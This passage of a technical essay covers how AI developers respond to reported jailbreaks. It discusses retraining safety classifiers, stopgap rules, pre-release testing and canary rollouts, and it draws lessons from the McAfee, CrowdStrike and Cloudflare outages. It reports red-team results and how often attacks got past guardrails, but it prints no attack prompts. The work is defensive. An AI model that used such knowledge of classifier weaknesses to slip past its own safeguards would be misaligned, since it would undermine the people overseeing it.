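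- Guard few-shot: the system adds the five most similar known attacks to the classifier's own prompt, without retraining it.
- Defense prompt: a language model writes a short reminder, which the system attaches to the user's prompt before the main model reads it.

Fine-tuning did best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for the strategies in the examples and by 93.6% for unseen variants. Pattern rules also did well on the familiar strategies, cutting the success rate more than fifteenfold after one example, but, much like narrow signatures, they lost much more of their effect on the variants.

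Proliferation accounted for much of the difference. Against the fine-tuned classifier, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average without the imitations and about 1.3% of the time with the full set. For pattern rules, the imitations reduced the success rate by only about half.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless prompts. Fine-tuning increased them only slightly, perhaps partly because the researchers trained the classifier on harmless prompts from WildChat, the same collection they used to count refusals. A more serious limitation is that they chose the variants in advance, while real attackers would see the new defense and keep adjusting. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

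### Retraining by the week and by the day

Piet and colleagues followed a defense over time, which *Rapid Response* did not do. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week. People labeled only the first month of data. After that, the current detector labeled each week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as using human labels throughout.

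Piet and colleagues attribute this success to how slowly the jailbreaks changed. Their dataset may exaggerate the slowness, because about 3,000 of the prompts came from only 76 distinct jailbreaks, which they sampled repeatedly and paired with different harmful requests. When people labeled only one week of data, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Against two families of automated attack that were absent from the data, even the better-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew harmful answers.

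Self-training could make things worse at the invented service. Its guardrail misses all 1,000 jailbreak attempts each day, so after a week it would have added 7,000 attempts to its own training data as examples of harmless prompts. The service needs some other way to detect the attack.

One possibility is a monitor by Piet and colleagues that tests what a prompt does rather than how it reads. When a prompt has drawn a harmful answer, the monitor swaps the harmful request for ten others and checks whether a test model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79% of the same unfamiliar attacks, but wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. At the hypothetical service, that could mean 100,000 conversations a day, far too many for people to read.

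*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfamiliar prompts instead. A small classifier measures how far each prompt lies from its training data and learns from the unusually distant ones. It reached its best performance against a new attack in a median of two update steps, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail. Afterward, its F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false positives, was still 85% on familiar prompts. But harmful requests do not always look unusual. When Ming and colleagues tried the method on two new kinds of misinformation in ordinary language, it never triggered an update.

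People at Sangfor confirm each new threat and prepare at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then take five hours to write about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. Checking and selecting the samples takes another three hours, and training takes six. Two of the six rounds that Ming and colleagues describe needed eight more hours of correction. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. Sangfor accepts a new version only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points.

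In two months, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats. People had to take over the other, an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. But the guardrail is small and the process covers only single exchanges, so a larger classifier that reads long conversations might take longer to retrain.

The choice of training samples had a large effect on false positives. In the gambling test, the chosen mix produced a classifier that caught 98.9% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. A different mix from the same batch produced one that caught 96.6% but wrongly flagged 8.0%. A hurried engineer who checked only whether the classifier stopped the attack might have released either one.

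### Starting from written rules

Sangfor's process begins with examples of an attack, while Anthropic's begins with the constitution. A language model writes synthetic examples from it, which Sharma and colleagues translate, paraphrase and combine with known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new threat, a developer can add a category to the constitution and repeat the process.

The researchers tested this flexibility with the version that guarded only against chemical weapons. In an automated test of 5,681 jailbreak attempts, it blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. The attempts used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data. A program had assembled the attempts from ready-made parts, so a determined person might get past the classifiers more often. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running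 the model by 23.7%.

New rules help most when the subject is new. When the disguise is new, the developer has to add to the techniques used to vary the training data. Sharma and colleagues found that a wider range of these techniques generally made the classifiers more robust. Sometimes the design also needs to change. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the 2025 pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request and cost about 50% more to run.

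The first check in their final system is a probe, a very simple classifier that reuses calculations the main model makes while writing its answer. For suspicious conversations, the system combines the probe's score with the stronger classifier's. The flag rate of 0.05% comes from a month in shadow mode, when the researchers recorded the system's decisions on real traffic without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the stronger classifier, and the whole system needed only 3.5% as much compute as the older pair of classifiers.

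Testers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk attack. At the older pair's rate, they would have found about four. Luck could explain some of the difference, because if the system were no better than the older pair, testers would still find one or none about one time in nine. No attack got the system to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

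A redesign like this is too slow for an emergency. It may also complicate later changes, because the probe depends on the inner workings of one model. A developer that retrains or replaces that model will probably have to retrain the probe too.

### A stopgap and its replacement

Precise changes take longer, so a developer can make a crude, reversible change at once and replace it later. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-4o. In a passage Willison (2025) quotes, the company says it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly. It began a full return to the previous model on Monday.

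Suppose the invented service needs 20 hours to retrain its classifier and handles about 8.3 million conversations and 833 jailbreak attempts in that time. The engineers could add a pattern rule that matches 70% of the attempts and 0.001% of harmless conversations. They could instead lower the threshold, which would stop 90% of the attempts but block another 2% of harmless conversations. Or they could switch off a feature that the jailbreak depends on and 5% of all conversations use. The table compares the results, again with invented figures.

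| Stopgap | Attempts that succeed | Harmless conversations disrupted | Disrupted per attempt stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 833 | 0 | – |
| Pattern rule | 250 | 83 | 0.14 |
| Lower threshold | 83 | 167,000 | 222 |
| Feature switched off | 0 | 417,000 | 500 |

The pattern rule disrupts so few conversations that the engineers should probably add it whatever else they do. Choosing the lower threshold instead would stop another 167 attempts but disrupt about 167,000 more conversations, or roughly 1,000 for each extra attempt stopped. That may be acceptable for a jailbreak that could contribute to a catastrophe, but it is hard to justify for a minor one. The pattern rule will probably become less effective, though, as attackers notice it and reword their prompts.

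A stopgap could become permanent. If the lower threshold stayed in place for a month, it would block about 6 million harmless conversations. Most of the people affected would not know why they were blocked, and an engineer who removed the lower threshold might be blamed if the jailbreak came back. Anthropic narrowed its broad biology block after about two months, but a developer with more urgent work might keep putting off such a change.

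A stopgap can also make it harder to tell whether its replacement works. If the pattern rule blocks a jailbreak before it reaches the retrained classifier, engineers don't learn whether the classifier would have caught it. They can find out by running saved attempts through the classifier alone before they delete the rule. They can also give each stopgap an owner and a review date when they create it. The stopgap should not expire automatically on that date, because the jailbreak may start working again before the replacement is ready.

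## Testing the change before anyone receives it

A change that stops the reported jailbreak can still cause problems elsewhere, so engineers need to test it before users get it. Antivirus vendors have long tested their updates for the same reason. But two of their worst accidents came from updates that had passed testing, because in each case a flaw in the testing concealed the fault.

### McAfee's update 5958

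At 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released update 5958 for VirusScan Enterprise, its product for businesses. McAfee had designed the update to detect W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files, but the update's pattern also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows program that runs many background services. According to The Register's *McAfee false positive bricks enterprise PCs worldwide* (2010), VirusScan quarantined the file and shut the machine down. The machine then could not load Windows and kept restarting.

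The machines also lost their network connections, which slowed repair. Many companies distributed updates with ePolicy Orchestrator, McAfee's tool for managing the machines on a network. Bruneau (2010) wrote in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that the tool seemed to have spread the bad update faster but could not undo it, because it could no longer reach the machines. Technicians had to repair them one by one. The head of a computer forensics firm, cited in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, estimated that each repair took about 30 minutes.

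McAfee said the update harmed only machines with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the newest version of XP. An analyst cited by ITBusiness.ca estimated that this version had half the business market. A security manager at one large company told The Register that machines with older service packs had failed too. Bruneau also received scattered reports of trouble with other versions of Windows.

VirusScan also had an option called "Scan Processes on Enable", which made it check programs that were already running when the scanner started. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) quotes a McAfee spokesperson as saying that companies were safe if they had left this option off, which was the default. If so, the accident hit customers who had chosen more protection than the default. That is a sensible choice, and the University of Cambridge turns the same option on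 in its settings for a later version of VirusScan. A vendor that tests only its default settings will miss faults that affect some of its most careful customers.

McAfee refused to say how many machines had failed, but put the share at less than 0.5% of its business customers. It claimed 60 million business users, so 0.5% would be 300,000, which is also the highest outside guess IEEE Spectrum mentions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update*, 50,000 machines reportedly started rebooting at one US multinational. Prince reports that several hospital emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries.

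On the day of the accident, McAfee's spokesperson said the update had "passed our quality testing". Late the next day, according to AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010), Barry McPherson, the executive in charge of support, blamed a recent change to the company's test environment. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010) gives a fuller account, based on a session that a McAfee engineer held with angry IT staff a month later. A colleague with about 15 years at the company had altered the test environment to match that of a government defense customer, and nobody had changed it back. The false positive on svchost.exe did not appear there. This account is second-hand, but it fits McPherson's shorter statement and explains how the update could pass.

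McAfee had already had a warning in March 2006, when its update 4715 identified hundreds of legitimate programs, including Microsoft Excel, as an obscure Windows 95 virus (Naraine, 2006, *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos*). *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2006) includes a report from an administrator who mistook the alarms for a real outbreak and made matters worse by forcing a scan of every machine. The fault appeared only in manual and scheduled scans, so a test of only the scanner that checks files as programs open them would have missed it.

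A McAfee director told CRN, in *McAfee Releases Flawed Patch*, that the company was reviewing how it developed and tested signatures. *Serious false positive hits users of old McAfee engines* (Virus Bulletin, 2009) describes another McAfee update, in mid-2009, that flagged Windows system files and crashed machines, apparently only those with an old version of VirusScan. The 2006, 2009 and 2010 faults each depended on a particular scan mode, engine version or setting. Such faults are easy to miss because a vendor has to test many combinations to find them.

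### CrowdStrike's Channel File 291

In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave its sensor a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The template's definition file listed 21 fields for engineers to fill in, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

This mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the interpreter then didn't need to look up a value. CrowdStrike later found that its testers had chosen the data for the automated tests by hand and had put a wildcard in that field every time. A stress test on March 5, using a template that matched any possible value, also passed. CrowdStrike released its first completed template of this kind the same day and three more in April. All four contained the wildcard and worked.

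On July 19, CrowdStrike prepared two more. One had a specific criterion in the 21st field, so the interpreter would have to look up the 21st value for the first time. The validator in the cloud checked the completed template against the definition, which listed 21 fields, and found nothing wrong. This check could not have caught the fault, because the definition and the validator were based on the same wrong assumption about the sensor. Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive, told Congress that the update "tested clean, or good". He added that the validator had been in use for more than a decade, according to Fox in *CrowdStrike all but assures Capitol Hill*.

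CrowdStrike says it released the templates when it did because of the stress test in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier releases. It did not first run the new templates through the interpreter or release them in stages.

The file, Channel File 291, went out at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows notified a sensor of activity involving a named pipe, the interpreter looked for the 21st value in a list of 20. It had no bounds check to confirm that the list was long enough, so it read whatever came next in memory and treated it as the address of a value. The address was invalid, and because the sensor's driver runs in the kernel, the error crashed Windows.

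Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran essential services, and the crashes grounded flights and interrupted hospital care. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it.

Machines that had received the file still had it on the disk. The sensor's driver loads early to catch malware that also starts early, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. A few recovered after repeated restarts. Otherwise, according to Microsoft's *KB5042421*, a technician had to start Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software, then find and delete the file and restart. Some machines also required the recovery key to their encrypted disks. Microsoft released a USB tool to speed up the work. Meyers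 said he had driven ten hours to get one customer running again, but that most machines recovered after CrowdStrike introduced an automated process the next day.

CrowdStrike's analysis, published on August 6, lists six findings, with one or more fixes for each.

| What CrowdStrike found | What it did |
|---|---|
| Its build tools did not compare the number of fields in a template with the number of values the sensor supplied | Added the comparison on July 27 and found no other template with the mismatch |
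| The interpreter had no bounds check | Added one on July 25, corrected the sensor to supply 21 values, and scheduled both fixes for existing sensors by August 9 |
| Tests covered too few kinds of criteria | Created automated tests that put a specific criterion in every field |
| The validator contained a logic error | Allowed only wildcards in the 21st field of this file, and scheduled a general check for August 19 |
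| Tests did not run each new completed template in the interpreter | Required tests of every new one before release |
| Completed templates went to everyone at once | Introduced a canary and successively wider rings, and gave customers more control over timing |

The first four fixes deal with this fault and others like it. The last two can also catch faults that nobody has thought of. Loading Channel File 291 on a single Windows machine would probably have exposed the fault, since the machine would have crashed at the next notification.

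### Tests for a classifier change

A safety classifier usually fails by giving a wrong verdict, as McAfee's update did, but the software around it can also crash, as CrowdStrike's did. Tests of a guardrail change have to cover both kinds of failure.

Engineers will naturally start by running the saved attempts from the reported attack through the new guardrail, with any stopgap turned off, along with variants kept out of the training data. They also need to check that the guardrail itself stopped each attempt, because if the main model refuses on its own, the test passes even if the new classifier is useless. CrowdStrike's tests passed in much the same way, because the wildcards meant the interpreter never had to read the missing value.

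Engineers should also rerun all earlier attacks and compare the results for each one, because retraining a classifier or editing its policy can weaken protection against them. Sangfor allows its score on each earlier threat to fall by up to five points, which may be too generous where a single harmful answer could do great damage. A new pattern rule or a lower threshold doesn't need this test if everything else stays the same, because it can only add blocks.

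To find false positives, engineers need a large set of harmless conversations, with extra weight on topics close to the jailbreak. Suppose 2% of the invented service's harmless conversations concern such topics, and the old guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of these while the new one blocks 2%. The change would block another 2,000 harmless conversations a day. But a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 200 on nearby topics, and wrongful blocks in the whole sample would rise from about 10 to about 12, which could easily be chance. If engineers fill half the sample with nearby topics, wrongful blocks among those 5,000 conversations would rise from about 50 to about 100, which is hard to miss.

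A weighted sample exaggerates the effect on the service as a whole, so engineers have to multiply each group's rate by its real share of traffic and add up the results. If the new guardrail still blocks about 0.08% of other harmless conversations, the overall rate is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.08%, or about 0.12%, compared with 0.10% before.

Engineers can find negative flips by running the old and new versions on the same conversations and reading those where the two disagree. Someone has to read the new blocks before counting them as mistakes, because recorded traffic contains some real attacks that the old guardrail missed.

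A single mistake can be bad enough to stop a release. After update 5958, McAfee planned what McPherson called "an expansive white list of critical system files", according to iTnews' *McAfee apologises for security update blunder*. A guardrail developer can similarly keep a short list of conversations that the guardrail must never block. It might include a parent asking what to do after a child has swallowed bleach, a nurse checking the maximum dose of a drug, and a programmer fixing an ordinary login page. Each entry should appear in several wordings, and developers should keep the list out of the training data, or the classifier may learn the entries and still block similar conversations.

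A developer can use the list to test a new guardrail but can't safely use it to overrule the guardrail on live traffic. McAfee planned to use its list on customers' machines as well as in testing, through a service that recognizes files by their digital fingerprints. This lets the product overrule a mistaken detection of svchost.exe without exempting malware that uses the same name. Conversations have no comparable fingerprint, so if a guardrail let through anything that looked like a poisoning emergency, attackers could make their requests look like one.

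Customers can also help choose the tests. According to Jason, McAfee planned a laboratory where customers could submit a copy of their standard machine for the company to test updates on. An AI developer could similarly ask large customers for typical conversations, which would be especially useful where it does not keep their traffic.

Malformed and very long inputs test the software around the classifier. After the crash, CrowdStrike used fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random or damaged inputs to see whether it breaks. For a guardrail, these could include empty messages, corrupted attachments and conversations longer than the classifier can read at once. Engineers should check that each input gets a verdict, that the verdict covers the whole conversation, and that it arrives in time. Slowness alone can cause an outage. Naraine mentions an April 2005 update from the antivirus vendor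 Trend Micro that could use all of a machine's processing capacity and lock it up.

Engineers also need to send some conversations through the exact production path, with the same classifier file, threshold, software and type of server that users will reach. Sharma and colleagues found that their system kept sending text after the classifier had flagged an answer, a fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. A retrained classifier may also give slightly higher scores overall, so the old threshold blocks more than before. If the service runs in several clouds or still supports old versions of an app, engineers should repeat the test on each cloud and app version, because a fault may affect only one, as McAfee's did in 2009.

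Finally, engineers can check the tests themselves by running them on a deliberately faulty classifier, such as one that blocks every mention of medicine, and confirming that they reject it. If McAfee had first tried an update that it knew would flag svchost.exe, its altered test environment would presumably have passed that update too, and the staff would have known that something was wrong.

### How much a clean result proves

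Even a good test may use too few conversations to reveal a rare fault. Let *p* be the share of harmless conversations that the new classifier blocks and the old one allowed. The chance that a test of *n* independent conversations finds none of these new blocks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
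- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 3,000 test conversations with no new wrongful blocks, engineers can therefore conclude only that the rate of such blocks is probably below 0.1%. The invented service handles 10 million conversations a day, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 new wrongful blocks a day, enough to double the present number. To rule out more than 1,000 a day with the same confidence, engineers need 30,000 conversations with no new wrongful blocks. A single new wrongful block among 3,000 conversations raises the upper bound on the rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

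The must-never-block list is far too short to measure the false-block rate. If it has 50 entries and all of them pass, the upper bound on that rate is still about 6%. The list is useful because blocking even one of its entries would be a serious failure.

Small tests are much better at catching large faults. If a new guardrail wrongly blocks a further 5% of harmless conversations, the chance that 100 of them all get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Testing 100 harmless conversations takes a minute or two and will almost certainly expose a fault of that size.

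The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, but tests against attacks are often not independent. In the dataset that Piet and colleagues used, about 3,000 prompts came from only 76 distinct jailbreaks. If all the prompts based on one jailbreak tend to succeed or fail together, a clean result on the whole set provides little more evidence than 76 independent trials would. The upper bound is then about 4%, not 0.1%. Adding another thousand prompts based on the same jailbreak would hardly lower it.

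The trials must also resemble what the system will meet in use. CrowdStrike took some confidence from the success of four earlier templates. The approximation 3/*n* doesn't work for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 53% on the failure rate. Even four thousand successes would not have helped if all of those templates had a wildcard in the 21st field, because the fault could appear only when a template had something else there. Attackers also look for guardrail inputs the developer has not tested, so a low failure rate on known attacks is a poor guide to the rate on future ones.

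### What fits into an hour

Computers can run most of these tests quickly. If the classifier takes one second per conversation, ten copies running at once can check 30,000 conversations in 50 minutes. Reading the results may take longer. If the new version blocks 60 conversations that the old one allowed, and a person needs a minute to judge each, the review adds an hour of work, although several people can share it and start before the run finishes.

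The table lists steps engineers could take in an hour, and those they could still take in ten minutes if the jailbreak is too dangerous to wait longer.

| Test | In an hour | In ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attack | Saved attempts and several hundred variants | Saved attempts |
| Earlier attacks | All of them | A few examples of each, if the change could weaken old protection |
| Harmless conversations | 30,000, weighted toward nearby topics | A few hundred, half of them on nearby topics |
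| Must-never-block list | Every entry | Every entry |
| Malformed and very long inputs | A standard set and some fuzz testing | The standard set |
| Production path | Every cloud and supported app version | The main service |

Engineers should never skip tests that take only ten minutes. In 2004, Kaspersky tested and issued its Santy signature in 22 minutes, so even a real emergency can leave time for a short test. Longer kinds of testing have to wait. Expert testers recruited by Cunningham and colleagues spent about 1,700 hours attacking one system, which is more time than any emergency allows.

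Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how many wrongful blocks it prevents for each jailbreak attempt that succeeds during the delay. At the invented service, about 42 attempts succeed during an hour of tests. If engineers push a faulty change to everyone at once, and it wrongly blocks a further 5% of conversations for an hour, that is about 20,800 wrongful blocks. If the tests reduce the chance of such a fault from one in 20 to one in 200, they prevent about 940 wrongful blocks on average, or 22 for each successful attempt. Only about 7 attempts succeed during the ten-minute tests, so if these are just as good at finding gross faults, they prevent about 135 wrongful blocks for each successful attempt. For a jailbreak so dangerous that each successful attempt is as bad as 100 wrongful blocks, the full hour is too long to wait, but the ten-minute tests are still worthwhile.

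A stopgap makes longer testing easier to justify. If a pattern rule stops 70% of attempts, only about 12 succeed during the hour of testing, and the tests prevent about 75 wrongful blocks for each attempt that succeeds.

These figures depend on pushing the change to everyone at once. If it goes first to a canary of 1% of users, a gross fault blocks about 210 conversations in an hour, and testing for it beforehand avoids only about nine blocked conversations on average. Judged by that benefit alone, even ten minutes of tests would be barely worthwhile. But the canary may not reveal that an old jailbreak works again, because few people in it are likely to try one. It may also include nobody whose child has just swallowed bleach, so a parent in a later ring could be the first to discover that mistake.

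## Releasing in stages and reading the canary

No set of tests covers everything that real users do, so engineers normally release a change first to a small group of users, called the canary. They compare the canary's results with everyone else's and release the change to a larger group only if nothing has gone wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guide to running large services, shows the benefit with a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If that version gets 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. But 1% may look like ordinary noise on a chart of the whole service, so engineers have to chart the canary separately to see the 20%.

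Engineers also have to wait long enough between rings to give faults a fair chance to appear. Some faults also require particular conditions. For instance, a classifier might fail only late in long conversations. According to Google, slowdowns typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run at a quiet hour can miss them.

Before the release starts, the team should decide which results will stop it, such as a canary block rate three times that of other users or a single crash of the classifier. People trying to shut down a jailbreak have a strong motive to explain away a bad number, which is harder if they agreed on the limit beforehand. Fixed limits also let software halt the release and return the canary to the previous version without waiting for anyone to notice.

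Google suggests watching perhaps a dozen metrics at most. Every extra metric can raise a false alarm, and engineers who see many false alarms start to ignore the canary. If twelve metrics each have an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a good release will set off at least one about 11% of the time.

Even a well-run canary release fails to prevent many incidents. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*.

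### What vendors now have to do

CrowdStrike had no canary for its data files when it crashed millions of machines in July 2024. Three months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) published *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide for software makers with contributions from Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike. It recommends that all code and configuration changes go through defined phases. After testing, a company's own staff use the new version, then a small group of customers, then gradually everyone else. Because the guide includes configuration, it covers data files like CrowdStrike's.

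CISA, FBI and ACSC also recommend written playbooks that set acceptable error rates and specify who must respond when a release exceeds them. Senior managers should approve the playbooks at least once a year, and staff should practice using them. During a rollout, teams "may need an automatic breaker" or an emergency stop button. The guide is voluntary and gives no ring sizes or waiting times. For urgent fixes, the agencies say only that companies should consider how fast to go, given their own and their customers' tolerance for risk.

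Microsoft has more power over antivirus vendors because their products depend on Windows. It presented gradual release as a core principle at a meeting with them in September 2024, according to its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). The next year it made gradual release of product updates a requirement for members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its program for security vendors. Under the rules in Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members must also use rings, monitor the results and test their procedures for handling incidents. Some vendors have documented their compliance in detail, as in WatchGuard's *Microsoft AMDR*. CrowdStrike says it meets the new standards, and its *One Year Later* (2025) describes an automated system that now releases detection content ring by ring and lets customers set separate schedules for test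 machines, workstations and critical systems.

Microsoft releases Defender updates first to hundreds of thousands of its employees and millions of internal devices. At each stage, it watches for false positives, crashes and slowdowns. Customers can choose how early their machines receive updates. For monthly software updates, Microsoft offers a beta channel for test machines, an early preview, a "staged" channel that it suggests for a representative 10% or so of an organization's machines, a later "broad" channel, and a 48-hour delay for critical systems.

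The faster daily detection updates have no beta channel, and customers can choose only between staged and broad release. Keeping a staged rollout but shortening it is a sensible model for urgent guardrail changes too.

### Silent detections

Antivirus vendors can also test a signature on customers' machines without letting it block anything. *Silent-Mode Signature Testing in Anti-Malware Processing* (Nazarov, 2013) explains why Kaspersky Lab wanted to do this. The company had to issue updates at least hourly, but testing one against its whole collection of files would take hours, so it could check each update against only part of the collection. The collection also lacked many programs that customers used.

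In Nazarov's design, the vendor sends out the new signature in silent mode. When the signature matches a file, the product sends the file's digital fingerprint to the vendor's server without alerting the user. If the fingerprint is on a list of known clean files, the match is a false positive, and the vendor can turn the signature off. If no false positives appear within a set time, the signature becomes active. A more tolerant version turns the signature off only after many apparent false positives. When there are fewer, analysts examine them.

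Kaspersky's experience in September 2014 shows how much trouble this can avoid. The company had silent signatures in place for tools of the Equation Group, a hacking group that some researchers link to the US National Security Agency. Kaspersky Lab's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* lists 43 of these signatures, with between one and 1,472,919 hits each. Two of them produced about 93% of the hits. Kaspersky attributes the large numbers to false positives, which it considers normal when analysts are writing signatures for rare malware. If those two signatures had been active, they could have disrupted a very large number of innocent files.

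Shadow mode, which records a new classifier's decisions without acting on them, does the same for a guardrail. If the invented service ran a new classifier this way on all its traffic, it would collect about 417,000 verdicts an hour without blocking anyone. Attackers would learn nothing about the new classifier, because the service would respond to them exactly as before.

No list of known clean conversations exists, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations on which the old and new classifiers disagree. This raises a privacy problem that Kaspersky also encountered. One of its silent signatures matched malware in an archive on a computer in the United States, and the product automatically sent the company the archive, which also contained four documents with classification markings. Kaspersky says its chief executive had the archive deleted, though the company was defending itself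 against accusations of spying when it published this account. A developer that uses shadow mode should decide in advance who may read the flagged conversations and how long to keep them.

Shadow mode also can't show what happens after a block. Some users will reword their question and carry on. A customer's app may crash when it receives a refusal, or the fallback model may slow down because too many blocked requests are sent to it. Engineers can find such problems only by letting the guardrail block requests.

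### When a logging rule took down Cloudflare

A detector in shadow mode can't wrongly block a request, but running it can still cause an outage. Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a worldwide outage this way in 2019. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes a new rule for the company's web application firewall, which screens requests for attacks. Cloudflare released the rule in "simulate" mode, which logs matches without blocking them, to measure its false positives and false negatives.

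The rule contained a badly written regular expression. To check text against a pattern, the firewall may try one way of dividing up the text, fail, back up and try another. The number of attempts can grow much faster than the length of the text. With a simplified version of Cloudflare's pattern, matching "x=x" takes 23 steps, but matching "x=" followed by twenty x's takes 555.

Cloudflare's automated tests checked whether the firewall correctly blocked or allowed a large collection of requests, and the new rule passed. The tests didn't check for excessive processor use, and an engineer had accidentally removed a safeguard against it a few weeks earlier.

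The rule went out at 13:42 UTC, through a system that usually delivers changes to every machine within about three seconds. Three minutes later, an automated test raised the first alarm. Processors handling web traffic were running at close to 100% of capacity around the world, and the company lost about 80% of its traffic. Engineers at first suspected an attack. By 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall, and at 14:07 they disabled it everywhere with a kill switch (a control that quickly turns off one component). Traffic returned to normal two minutes later.

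Cloudflare already released ordinary software in rings. New code went first to a location that served only employees, then to one with some non-paying customers, then to three locations around the world, and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages because the process could take hours or days. This rule was not an emergency, though skipping the stages might have been reasonable for a rule against an attack in progress. Afterward, Cloudflare decided to stage firewall rules too, while keeping the ability to push one worldwide during an active attack.

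Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019), a blog analysis of the outage, points out that the simulated rules ran on the same machines as the enforced ones. A developer can avoid this by copying conversations to separate machines and running the new classifier there. If those machines fail, users won't notice. This is harder with a probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, because it uses the main model's internal calculations. Engineers who have to run a shadow detector alongside the live system should release it in rings, as they would a detector that blocks.

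### How long the canary has to run

At the invented service, a canary of 1% of users has about 4,170 conversations an hour. The guardrail normally blocks 0.10% of them, or about four. Suppose a faulty change triples the rate to 0.30%. Engineers want no more than a 1% chance of halting a good release and a 90% chance of catching this fault. The number of conversations they need is approximately

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

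Here *p*₀ is the normal rate and *p*₁ the faulty one. The constants come from the normal distribution: *z*₁ is 2.326 for a 1% risk of a false alarm, and *z*₂ is 1.282 for a 90% chance of detection. The two terms in brackets allow for chance variation in the block count without the fault and with it. Putting in the figures gives

*n* = (2.326 × 0.0316 + 1.282 × 0.0547)² / 0.002² ≈ 5,200

At 4,170 conversations an hour, that takes about 75 minutes. The same formula gives very different times for other faults.

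| Fault | Rate that engineers watch | Normal | Faulty | Conversations needed | Time in a 1% ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks triple | All conversations | 0.10% | 0.30% | 5,200 | 75 minutes |
| Wrongful blocks rise only in security work | All conversations | 0.10% | 0.195% | 18,700 | 4.5 hours |
| The same fault in security work | Security conversations only | 1% | 20% | 15 | 45 minutes |

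The last two rows concern a fault that affects only security work, which makes up 0.5% of the service's traffic. The new guardrail blocks one in five of these conversations, up from one in a hundred. People who do security work would find the service almost unusable, yet the overall block rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Engineers who track security conversations separately can spot the fault in a sixth of the time, even though the canary handles only about 21 such conversations an hour.

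The formula is rough when it predicts only a few blocks. With 16 security conversations, halting at two blocks catches the fault 86% of the time and has a 1.1% risk of a false alarm. To meet both targets, engineers need 25 conversations, or about 72 minutes, and a halt at three blocks. Small counts also affect the first row, though less, and the exact answer there is about 5,900 conversations, or 85 minutes, with a halt at 13 blocks.

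Tracking every topic this way would bring back false alarms. With twenty topics, each with a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%. It makes more sense to track a few topics close to the jailbreak, where the new guardrail is most likely to make mistakes.

These calculations treat the normal rate as known, which is reasonable if engineers estimate it from the other 99% of users over the same period. If they instead compared the canary with a second group of the same size, they would need about 13,000 conversations in each, which would take just over three hours. Google considers it risky to compare the canary with its own results from before the change, because people use a service differently at different times. A Monday release might look bad only because it was compared with a weekend.

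### Looking more than once

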